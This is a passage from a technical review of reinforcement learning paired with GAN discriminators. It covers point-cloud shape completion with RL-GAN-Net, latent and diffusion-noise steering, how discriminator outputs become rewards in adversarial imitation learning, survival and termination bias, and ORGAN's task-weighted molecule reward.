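At the weight that Sarmad and colleagues used, the complete chair gets the highest reward, $-3.0-1.2+1.8=-2.4$. Halving the weight makes the broken chair the best choice, and raising it to 0.5 makes the agent prefer an aeroplane. In this example, the complete chair gets the highest reward only when the weight is between 0.0075 and 0.39.

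Sarmad and colleagues also trained agents with only parts of the reward. An agent rewarded only by the discriminator produced realistic shapes unrelated to the scan. The Chamfer distance alone gave poor results, which they attribute to the difficulty of steering 2,048 points with one number. The encoding distance alone usually produced a shape in the right category but with the wrong details, and adding the Chamfer distance improved the fit.

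### Results by share of missing points

Sarmad and colleagues tested the repaired shapes with PointNet, a network that classifies point clouds. PointNet identified 99.4 per cent of undamaged shapes correctly. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on damaged shapes before and after repair.

| Points missing | Damaged scan | Autoencoder | Agent | Agent with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.6 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
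| 30% | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 97.2 |
| 40% | 85.2 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| 50% | 73.9 | 80.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| 70% | 50.2 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 |

The agent helps most when the damage is severe. With 20 per cent of the points missing, its output is slightly harder to classify than the untouched scan.

This test shows only whether the shape's category is recognisable. A system that replaced every damaged chair with the same typical chair would do well on it. The Chamfer distance to the complete original is a stricter test, and the agent had little advantage on it. With 70 per cent of the points missing, the agent was almost level with the autoencoder, and with 20 per cent missing, the unrepaired scan was closest to the original. Sarmad and colleagues point out that the autoencoder was trained to minimise this distance, and that the surviving points of a scan match the original exactly. By eye,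 they judged the agent's shapes clearly better when most of the points were missing.

Sarmad and colleagues added a switch between the autoencoder and the agent because the two fail in different conditions. The autoencoder preserves a scan's details when most of the scan is intact, but its output deteriorates quickly as the hole grows. The agent does better with large holes, but its shapes vary less in their details, and Sarmad and colleagues concede that it often did little more than find the right category. The frozen discriminator scores the encodings from both, and the switch keeps the more realistic one. This brought the shapes closer to the originals by Chamfer distance, but raised classification accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Because the discriminator scores only realism, the switch cannot reject a convincing shape of the wrong kind, and the system still sometimes completed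 a scan as the wrong category.

### Sums and faces

*Controlling the Latent Space of GANs through Reinforcement Learning* (Abbasian, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same design to handwritten digits. The agent receives an encoded image of a digit and a number to add. Given a picture of a 5 and the number 2, it should choose a latent vector that produces a picture of a 7. The latent vector has five numbers because the digits generated with only two lacked variety. The agent learns with TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two value networks and uses the lower of their predictions, since a single network tends to overestimate.

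The reward is 30 times a classifier's probability for the correct answer plus the discriminator's score, so it favours correctness far more than realism. On 10,000 test images the system reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, which fell to 81.8 per cent when Abbasian and colleagues added noise to the input. However, they judged the results with the same classifier and discriminator that had supplied the reward, so an image that misled the classifier would have counted as a success.

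The task is also easier than it looks, because the reward does not require the new digit's handwriting to resemble the old one's. A system could earn almost the full reward by recognising the input digit, doing the addition and looking up one of ten stored latent vectors.

In *Attribute Controllable Beautiful Caucasian Face Generation by Aesthetics Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used an agent to steer EigenGAN, a face generator in which individual latent numbers control recognisable features such as the fringe, lighting, smile or lipstick colour. The agent adjusts up to five features one at a time, choosing one of 17 values for each, and receives the updated picture before the next choice. A network that Jin and colleagues had trained on people's ratings of 5,500 faces then scores the finished picture for beauty. The reward does not use the discriminator.

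For each face, the agent tries five sequences of choices and compares each score with the average of the five, much as GRPO later did for text. Jin and colleagues also rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied. In a test where the agent could adjust only the fringe, the entropy of its choice started at about 2.8, the value for 17 equally likely options. Without the extra reward, the entropy fell below 0.3, meaning the agent nearly always chose the same option. It stayed above 2.3 when the reward was included, and the scores were higher.

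On 80 test faces, adjusting two features raised the average beauty score from 0.545 to 0.601. Eight volunteers also chose the version with all five adjustments most often. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which applies the Fréchet distance to image features, worsened from 41.07 to 47.11. The faces had become less like the real ones, which is unsurprising because no part of the agent's reward measured realism.

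The agent also reproduced quirks of the scoring network. The rated photographs included few broad grins, and the agent replaced bright smiles with slightly pursed lips. About 72 per cent of the photographs showed Asian faces, and the network favoured dark hair so strongly that Jin and colleagues stopped the agent from changing hair colour. The agent also gave some male faces reddish lipstick.

### Agents outside the latent space

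Two other designs use a reward to improve how a GAN is built or trained. Mustafa (2024), in *Enhancing GANs with Contrastive Learning-Based Multistage Progressive Finetuning SNN*, sends a reward to the discriminator of a GAN that generates images of breast tissue. A separate network, trained beforehand, compares real and generated images and returns a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1. The discriminator's loss then becomes

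$$L'_D = L_D - 0.3\,S$$

Mustafa reports a better FID for this system than for an improved standard GAN, 44.04 against 51.26. But $S$ depends only on the images and the comparison network, so its derivative with respect to the discriminator's parameters $\theta_D$ is zero. Therefore $\nabla_{\theta_D}L'_D=\nabla_{\theta_D}L_D$, and the discriminator receives the same update with or without the reward. The generator's loss does not contain the reward. If the equations describe the program correctly, the improvement must have another cause, such as random variation between training runs. Mustafa also describes the GAN as an agent that maximises the reward, but the system has no policy that chooses actions, so it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

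*AGAN* (Wang and Huan, 2019) uses an agent to design the networks themselves. The agent chooses the operations in the generator and discriminator and how those operations connect. Each design trains for 5,000 steps, and the agent learns by REINFORCE from the quality of the resulting images. Reinforcement learning has a clearer role here because the choices are discrete and the reward is available only after a GAN has trained. The search covered about 20,000 designs and used 200 graphics processors for six days.

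The reward came from the Inception Score. This measure uses an image classifier and is high when the classifier is confident about each image but assigns different images to different classes. Wang and Huan converted the score $\mathrm{IS}$ into a reward with

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{IS}-1}{11.24-\mathrm{IS}}$$

where 11.24 is the score of real images. The formula gives extra weight to progress near the top, so an increase from 5 to 6 adds about 0.3 to the reward, while an increase from 8 to 9 adds 1.4.

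Wang and Huan also used the Inception Score to judge the finished designs. On small photographs generated without class labels, their best design scored 8.29, slightly above the 8.22 of SN-GAN, a strong design by human researchers. On FID, where lower is better, the agent's design did much worse, scoring 30.5 against SN-GAN's 21.7. The agent found a design that did well on the measure it was rewarded for, but the evidence that its images were better overall is weak.

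### Is reinforcement learning needed to choose a latent vector?

RL-GAN-Net has neither delayed consequences nor a reward without derivatives to justify reinforcement learning. Its agent makes one decision, and gradients can pass through the generator, the decoder, the discriminator and both distances. The policy could therefore learn from the derivative of the actual reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_z\, r(s,z)\big|_{z=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

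This is DDPG's update with the reward $r$ in place of the value network $Q$. Since each episode has one step, $Q$ is only a learned approximation of $r$. Ordinary backpropagation could train the same policy without a value network, a memory or random exploration. Exploration might still help if the reward has several peaks, because a gradient leads only to a nearby one. Sarmad and colleagues did not test ordinary backpropagation, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning produced a better policy.

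RL-GAN-Net was compared with gradient search only on speed. Agrawal and Gurumurthy (2018), in *High Fidelity Semantic Shape Completion for Point Clouds using Latent Optimization*, had used nearly the same three losses and sent their gradients back to the latent vector. Their method starts from a rough guess, improves it in many small steps and stops when the discriminator's score begins to fall. It took 324 seconds for 50 shapes, or about 6.5 seconds each, while RL-GAN-Net's agent needs about a millisecond. Agrawal and Gurumurthy note that larger batches would reduce their method's time per shape.

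A trained encoder offers similar speed without reinforcement learning. Agrawal and Gurumurthy used one to make the rough guess. While training the GAN, they also used ordinary gradient descent to train a small network to recover the latent vector from an encoding. In a typical run, even before the search improved it, this guess was about as good as the output of an autoencoder trained specifically to repair damaged shapes. This encoder would have been the most informative comparison for RL-GAN-Net, because it also maps a damaged scan to a latent vector in a single pass.

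When speed matters less, gradient search can produce more accurate shapes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised 3D Shape Completion through GAN Inversion*, try hundreds of random latent vectors, keep the best and refine it with 120 or 800 gradient steps, depending on the type of object. To avoid penalising generated points that fill the hole in the scan, they compare the scan only with the five generated points nearest to each scanned point.

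Their average Chamfer distance to the complete originals was 14.9 × 10⁻⁴, against 22.4 × 10⁻⁴ for pcl2pcl, which uses a trained network to map the encoding of a partial shape to that of a complete one. Some of this advantage may arise because Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the generator for every scan, whereas RL-GAN-Net keeps it fixed.

*Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison on GANs, between Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a sampler trained by reinforcement learning. The aim is to sample many good latent vectors instead of finding a single best one. The target probability of a latent vector is proportional to its original probability times the exponential of its reward, the same Bayesian form that Korbak and Perez found behind the KL penalty. The trained sampler builds each latent vector from noise in small steps and needs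 only the value of the reward, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the latent space by following gradients.

Both methods were tested on SN-GAN, where the task was to produce small photographs of a given class, and on StyleGAN3, where it was to produce faces that match a written description.

| Task and measure | No steering | Gradient-based sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
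| SN-GAN: log-probability of the right class (higher is better) | −5.37 | **−3.26** | −3.84 |
| SN-GAN: FID (lower is better) | 97.1 | 75.3 | **68.1** |
| StyleGAN3: reward for matching the description (higher is better) | −1.52 | −0.62 | **1.23** |
| StyleGAN3: diversity (higher is better) | **0.36** | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The results on SN-GAN are mixed. On StyleGAN3, the sampler trained by reinforcement learning received a much higher reward but produced less varied faces. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the gradient-based method sometimes got stuck among latent vectors with low rewards, which supports the argument that exploration can help even when gradients are available.

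The case for reinforcement learning is stronger when gradients are unavailable or hard to compute. In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues rewarded a protein generator for structures with a varied mix of folding patterns, using a reward that had no usable derivative. Reinforcement learning raised the average log-reward from −1.33 to 0.42, while a random search that also needed no gradients reached −0.64. For Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, gradients exist but would have to pass through the reward model, the image decoder and every generation step. Venkatraman and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding, and their sampler raised the reward from 0.79 to 1.27 without it.

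### Choosing the noise for diffusion models

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. A policy can choose this starting noise, just as RL-GAN-Net's agent chooses a latent vector. *NoiseAR* (2025) describes a policy that builds the noise for an image one patch at a time, basing each patch on the earlier ones, and receives a reward for the finished picture. This design splits one large choice into a sequence of smaller ones. The image generator doesn't require this split, since it can't start until it has all the noise.

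Robot control involves a real sequence of decisions, because each movement changes what the robot observes next. Some robots use a diffusion model to turn noise and an observation into a movement. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the frozen diffusion model as part of the environment and trains a small policy to choose its noise. The policy learns from the outcome of the robot's movements, so no gradient has to pass through the denoising steps. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) trains a similar policy with PPO, and *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) applies the approach to both diffusion models and the closely related flow models. These systems are trained on task rewards and have no discriminator. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion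 Steering* (2026) compares adjusting the noise with correcting the movement afterwards. On a simulated walking robot, correcting the movement soon stopped helping, while adjusting the noise kept improving performance and gave a much better final result.

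## How should a discriminator's output be turned into a reward?

The text generators described above all learned from a discriminator's output $D$, but they converted it into a reward in different ways. SeqGAN used $D$ itself, MaskGAN used $\log D$, and ScratchGAN used $2D-1$. All three rewards increase with $D$. Researchers who train robots and game players by imitation have studied the choice of function most closely, and their experiments show that it can determine whether an agent learns its task at all.

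### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations, without any reward from the task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits the policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. It has a form of exposure bias, because a small mistake can take the agent to a state that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger mistakes.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced an alternative, GAIL. Its discriminator receives a state and an action taken in that state, and estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the expert. In each round the agent acts, the discriminator trains on the agent's pairs and the expert's, and the policy takes a reinforcement learning step with the reward $-\log(1-D)$. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite definition of $D$, the probability that the pair came from the agent,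 and write the same quantity as a cost, $\log D$.) In the earlier notation, $p$ is now how often the expert takes each action in each state, and $q$ is how often the policy does.

On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. It matched the expert at making a humanoid walk, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a simple robot arm to a target. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

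Its successor, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a reward that could train new policies later, in changed conditions. GAIL's discriminator cannot provide one, because if training succeeds it ends at one half everywhere. AIRL therefore builds the policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ into the discriminator and pays the logit:

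$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad \log D-\log(1-D) = f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The learned function $f$ remains useful after training, and the term $-\log\pi$ rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot running, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

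### Four forms of the reward

| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | Sign and bounds | As $D$ nears 0 | As $D$ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Positive, below 1 | Levels off at 0 | Levels off at 1 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Negative, no lower bound | Falls without limit | Levels off at 0 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Positive, no upper bound | Levels off at 0 | Rises without limit |
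| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either sign, no bounds | Falls without limit | Rises without limit |

A policy gradient never differentiates the reward, so the agent learns only from differences between the rewards of its samples. Where the reward function levels off, those differences almost vanish. For two bad samples with scores of 0.001 and 0.01, $\log D$ gives the second a reward 2.3 higher than the first, but $-\log(1-D)$ gives it a reward only 0.009 higher. For scores of 0.99 and 0.999, the difference is 0.009 under $\log D$ and 2.3 under $-\log(1-D)$.

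GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which restores the size of small differences, but the form of the reward still affects which samples become more likely. Suppose a language model writes three answers to a prompt and the discriminator scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward is $D$ or the logit, the middle answer has an advantage of zero. If it is $\log D$, the advantages are −1.37, 0.37 and 1.00, so training makes the middle answer more likely. If it is $-\log(1-D)$, they are −1.00, −0.37 and 1.37, so training makes that answer less likely.

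### The distance that each form reduces

If the discriminator is optimal, the logit is the log-density ratio $\log(p/q)$, and paying it makes the policy reduce the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log q(x)-\log p(x)]$. The parameters $\theta$ affect this average in two ways, through the samples and through $\log q$ inside the brackets. Differentiating both gives

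$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log q(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log q(x)\big]$$

The last term is zero because the probabilities in $q$ always sum to one. This leaves the policy gradient with the logit as its reward.

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) matches AIRL with the reverse KL divergence in this way, and GAIL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The same calculation works for the other forms and for the density ratio $D/(1-D)$, which reproduces maximum likelihood by the ScratchGAN identity and so reduces the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

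An example shows how the choice affects diversity. Suppose a set of reviews is half praise and half complaints, except for one in a million that is gibberish. One generator produces only praise. Another produces half gibberish, a quarter praise and a quarter complaints. The table gives each generator's distance from the data, where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$.

| Reward | Distance it reduces | Only praise | Half gibberish |
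|---|---|---|---|
| $D/(1-D)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | infinite | 0.69 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,m)$, twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| $D$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$ | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| $\log D$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.26 | 5.8 |

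Under the logit, the penalty for writing gibberish is nine times the penalty for writing no complaints at all. A policy that cannot match the data exactly will therefore tend to drop some kinds of output to avoid producing bad ones. In theory, a flexible enough policy would drop none, because all five distances are zero only when $q$ equals $p$. In practice, a policy gradient learns only from the policy's own samples, so a generator that has stopped writing complaints never receives a reward for one, whichever form the reward takes.

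In imitation learning, this narrowing can be an advantage. If some demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, a policy that averages them would hit the obstacle. In the experiments of *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019), policies trained on the reverse KL divergence settled on one of the demonstrated behaviours, while those trained on the forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence mixed them unsafely. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) cites this danger as a common argument for the reverse KL divergence. For a generator of reviews or melodies, however, the same narrowing is a step towards mode collapse.

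A reward can match a divergence in theory and still steer the policy badly. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* introduced FAIRL, which gives a reward of $-\ell e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the logit. The average of this reward equals minus the forward KL divergence. But the reward changes whenever the policy does, and the policy gradient treats it as fixed. An action that the expert takes twice as often as the agent gets −1.39, while one it takes half as often gets 0.35, so each update pushes the agent away from the actions that the expert takes more often than the agent does. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that FAIRL did poorly on both of their sets of tasks. They attribute this to its steep, unbounded penalties, but the direction of the updates may also have contributed.

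### How the sign changes the length of an episode

These derivations ignore when an episode (one run of the task) ends. The agent usually receives no reward after that. If the reward at every step is positive, the agent can gain by prolonging the episode, which is called survival bias. If the reward at every step is negative, it can gain by ending the episode early, which is called termination bias.

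*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, then back to state 1 and to state 2 again before reaching the goal.

The move from state 1 to state 2 makes up half of each agent's actions, so an optimal discriminator gives it 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's actions and a quarter of the other agent's, so it gets $0.5/(0.5+0.25)=2/3$. The expert never goes back, so that move gets 0. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the three moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. If each step's reward counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the totals are

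$$\text{expert: } 0.693+0.99\times1.099=1.78$$

$$\text{looping agent: } 0.693+0+0.99^2\times0.693+0.99^3\times1.099=2.44$$

The looping agent receives more reward than the expert, even though the discriminator identifies the backward move perfectly and gives it the lowest possible reward. Using $D$ as the reward instead has the same effect, with 1.64 for the loop and 1.16 for the expert.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when looping pays in general. Suppose a perfect discriminator pays $R$ for each of the expert's actions and nothing for any other. Just before the end, the agent can take the final action and earn $R$, or it can alternate for ever between a wrong action and a right one. With discount $\gamma$, the second plan earns

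$$\gamma R+\gamma^3R+\gamma^5R+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

This is at least $R$ whenever $\gamma\geq0.618$. At the usual discount of 0.99, looping earns about 50 times as much as finishing.

Negative rewards cause trouble when a good episode is long, because the agent can get a higher return by ending it early. Suppose a walking robot already matches its expert, so that $D=0.5$ at every step. With $\log D$ as the reward, 1,000 steps of perfect walking give a discounted return of $-69$. If the robot instead throws itself to the ground on the first step and gets $D=0.1$, the episode ends with a return of $-2.3$.

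The reward's sign can also help an agent for reasons unrelated to imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used $-\log(1-D)$ with an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5. The agent used no demonstrations and received the same positive reward whatever it did, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good result with a positive reward on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

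### A reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, adds an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator trains on this state along with the others, so it can learn whether the expert's episodes end there too, and the agent keeps receiving the resulting reward. If the added state pays $c$ per step, the value of the last real step rises by

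$$\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\gamma^3c+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c$$

If the added state in the three-state task earns 0.693 per step and the other rewards stay the same, the expert now earns 69.7 and the looping agent 69.0. The expert earns more because it starts collecting the added state's reward two steps earlier. Kostrikov and colleagues had the value network learn the infinite sum of these rewards, because training was much less stable when they computed it directly from the formula.

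Discriminator-Actor-Critic was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as fast as possible, with 600 human demonstrations. An agent trained with $-\log(1-D)$ and no added state failed completely, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic soon learned to imitate the demonstrators. The method's published pseudocode uses the logit, so the improvement may have come partly from the change of reward. The method also trains the discriminator on a memory of past attempts, and on standard tasks it needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL.

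Separate experiments in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) support the explanation. When episodes varied in length, $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards, but this advantage disappeared when the agents had the added state. The logit then worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, slightly ahead of $\log D$, while $-\log(1-D)$ worked better with human demonstrations.

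The added state is a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. The agent enters the same state whether it reaches its goal or falls into lava, so a high reward for ending like the expert is also given for falling into lava.

### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, using the logit as the reward and leaving the task unchanged. They call this reward neutral because it can be positive or negative. In their idealised argument, the expert's actions receive $R$ and all others receive $-R$. Each wrong action in a loop then cancels the reward from a right one, so no loop yields more reward than finishing the task. Ending early with a wrong action also yields less than following the expert.

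They compared the rewards on five small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a goal square or open the right door. With $-\log(1-D)$, the agent almost never succeeded, and its episodes ran until the time limit. With the logit, it succeeded in all test runs on the two tasks with only one possible ending. On the three tasks that could also end in failure, it succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent of runs with the logit, compared with 83 to 93 per cent for $\log D$ and 26 to 76 per cent for Discriminator-Actor-Critic.

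The logit's lead over $\log D$ is modest, given that the results are averaged over three training runs. The Discriminator-Actor-Critic agents used Jena and colleagues' own version of the method, which learned only from new attempts, so their results are weaker evidence about the original. Termination bias was easy to see in a task with four doors, any of which ended the episode. When the discriminator was untrained and every step brought the same penalty, the agent opened the nearest door.

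All five tasks reward finishing quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight forms of reward on six simulated robots, most of which have to keep moving. The table shows five of them, trained with PPO on five demonstrations. A score near 1 means successful imitation.

| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
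|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| $\log D$ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| $e^{D}$ | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Every form worked on HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length. Their results differ only on the four tasks where a fall ends the episode, as the sign explanation predicts. However, a positive sign is not sufficient. The reward $e^D$ is always between 1 and 2.72, yet it failed on Ant. Wang suspects that it rewards obviously bad actions too much early in training.

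The logit's failures on these tasks may seem odd for a neutral reward, but the earlier derivation helps explain them. With an optimal discriminator, the logit's average over the policy's own actions is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\leq0$$

The reward is therefore negative on average until the policy matches the expert. It is most negative at the start of training, when an unskilled agent can most easily learn to fall over because that ends the episode and stops the negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues observed this in AIRL, whose agents often ended episodes early instead of imitating the expert. The learning algorithm also matters, since the logit worked very well on BipedalWalker when Wang replaced PPO with TD3.

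### Bounded and unbounded rewards

Chirra and colleagues searched for a better reward automatically. They started with the rewards of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL, along with $\log D$. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly combined pairs of formulas into new ones. Each candidate then trained an agent on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders, and the search kept those whose agents behaved most like the expert. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

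$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big]=\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the logit and $\sigma(\ell)=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, which is just $D$. The second factor makes the reward drop faster than $D$ for poor actions. At $D=0.1$, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.001, 0.25 and 0.89.

On Space Invaders, the new reward raised the agent's score by 12.5 per cent over GAIL. It also beat all four starting formulas on two other arcade games, and its average score on a set of simulated robots was higher than any of theirs. When Chirra and colleagues varied how they regularized the discriminator, the new reward outperformed GAIL's under three of five settings.

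They attribute the improvement to how the new reward scores bad actions. During training, most logits lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, where the agent was acting almost at random. At −2, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its value at 0, so the agent keeps receiving reward for near-random behaviour. The new reward falls to less than 1 per cent of its value at 0. When they tested the two factors separately, $\sigma(\ell)$ did worst, $\sigma(2\ell)$ did better and their product did best.

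The new reward is always positive, so it should still have survival bias. These tests could not detect that bias, because every robot episode lasted 1,000 steps and the arcade games reward staying alive. The older rewards again followed the pattern in Wang's results. AIRL's logit did slightly better than GAIL's reward on the fixed-length robot tasks. It did poorly on the arcade games, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to its mostly negative values.

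An application to nuclear fusion shows the problems of the unbounded logit. In *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to set the voltages of 17 magnetic coils that shape the plasma in a simulated reactor. Their discriminator compares the policy's behaviour with records of 1,115 real plasma discharges under a conventional controller. The policy also earns a task reward, weighted twice as heavily as the discriminator's, for moving the plasma towards the desired shape.

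Wu and colleagues replaced $-\log(1-D)$ with the logit, arguing that the old reward punishes bad actions too weakly and saturates as $D$ approaches 1. They are right about the weak punishment, because the old reward levels off near $D=0$. However, it does not saturate as $D$ approaches 1, but rises without limit, almost exactly as the logit does.

The logit, however, can let a few confident judgements dominate an update, because a score of one in a million gives a reward of −13.8 while most actions earn between −2 and 2. Wu and colleagues therefore rescaled the combined reward continually during training. By the end, the discriminator gave the agent an average score of about 0.5 and the historical records about 0.6, which suggests close imitation. But they did not report a run with the old reward, so the benefit of the change is unknown. Survival and termination bias could not arise because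 every training episode was limited to 32 steps.

Rescaling rewards needs care when the agent can influence an episode's length. Dividing them by a positive number preserves their signs, but subtracting a running average adds or removes a fixed amount of reward at each step, which can bring back either bias. The arbitrary constant in a Wasserstein discriminator's scores causes the same problem.

### Paying a text generator by the token

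A language model ends its own episode by writing an end token, so a reward for every token can control how much it writes. Suppose the discriminator scores each token 0.5. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, a 20-token sentence totals 13.9 and a 10-token sentence 6.9, which encourages padding. The totals become −13.9 and −6.9 with $\log D$, which encourages stopping early. MaskGAN could safely use $\log D$ for each word because the number of blanks was fixed. ScratchGAN's reward, $2D-1$, is zero at $D = 0.5$, so writing more doesn't change the total reward of a policy that matches the data.

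In theory, the logit also avoids the problem. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if $D$ judges each token optimally given the ones before it,

$$\sum_{t}\big[\log D_t-\log(1-D_t)\big]=\sum_t\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}=\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The sum must include the end token, so that stopping too soon lowers the reward. A real discriminator makes errors, which add up over the length of an answer. If its logit is 0.1 too low at every token, the reward is 20 too low for a 200-token answer but only 2 too low for a 20-token answer.

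Scoring only the finished text removes this incentive. Each text then receives one reward whatever its length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't favour longer or shorter texts, provided that later rewards are not discounted. The reward's sign no longer matters, and the reward can even come from a discriminator trained on pairs of texts, whose Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another. SeqGAN's completions also avoid the incentive, because they estimate the final score from each position instead of adding up separate rewards. The discriminator may still give higher scores to texts of a certain length, but only because it has learned that real texts tend to have that length.

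The disadvantage is that the discriminator has fewer examples to learn from, since each text provides one example instead of one for every token. Fu and colleagues tested this in robot control, using a discriminator that judged entire episodes. With 50 demonstrations, it overfitted easily and gave the policy little useful guidance. On the four-legged robot, the agent trained with this discriminator scored 461, against 1,359 for GAIL, which judged one action at a time.

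## What happens when a task reward is added to the discriminator's?

Because a discriminator's score rewards only resemblance to the data set, a chemist who wants molecules with better properties needs a task reward as well. Guimaraes, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2017), in *Objective-Reinforced Generative Adversarial Networks (ORGAN) for Sequence Generation Models*, added one to SeqGAN. Their system, ORGAN, writes molecules as strings of characters in which letters stand for atoms, so that "CCO" is ethanol. A finished string $Y$ earns

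$$R(Y)=\lambda\,D(Y)+(1-\lambda)\,O(Y)$$

where $O$ is the task reward, which chemistry software calculates on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight $\lambda$ of 1 gives SeqGAN, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward. Guimaraes and colleagues used 0.5 unless they were studying the weight itself.

The weight determines which kind of molecule pays best. Suppose three molecules have the invented scores below.

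| Molecule | $D$ | $O$ | Reward at $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive chain | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.90** | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Plausible and useful | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
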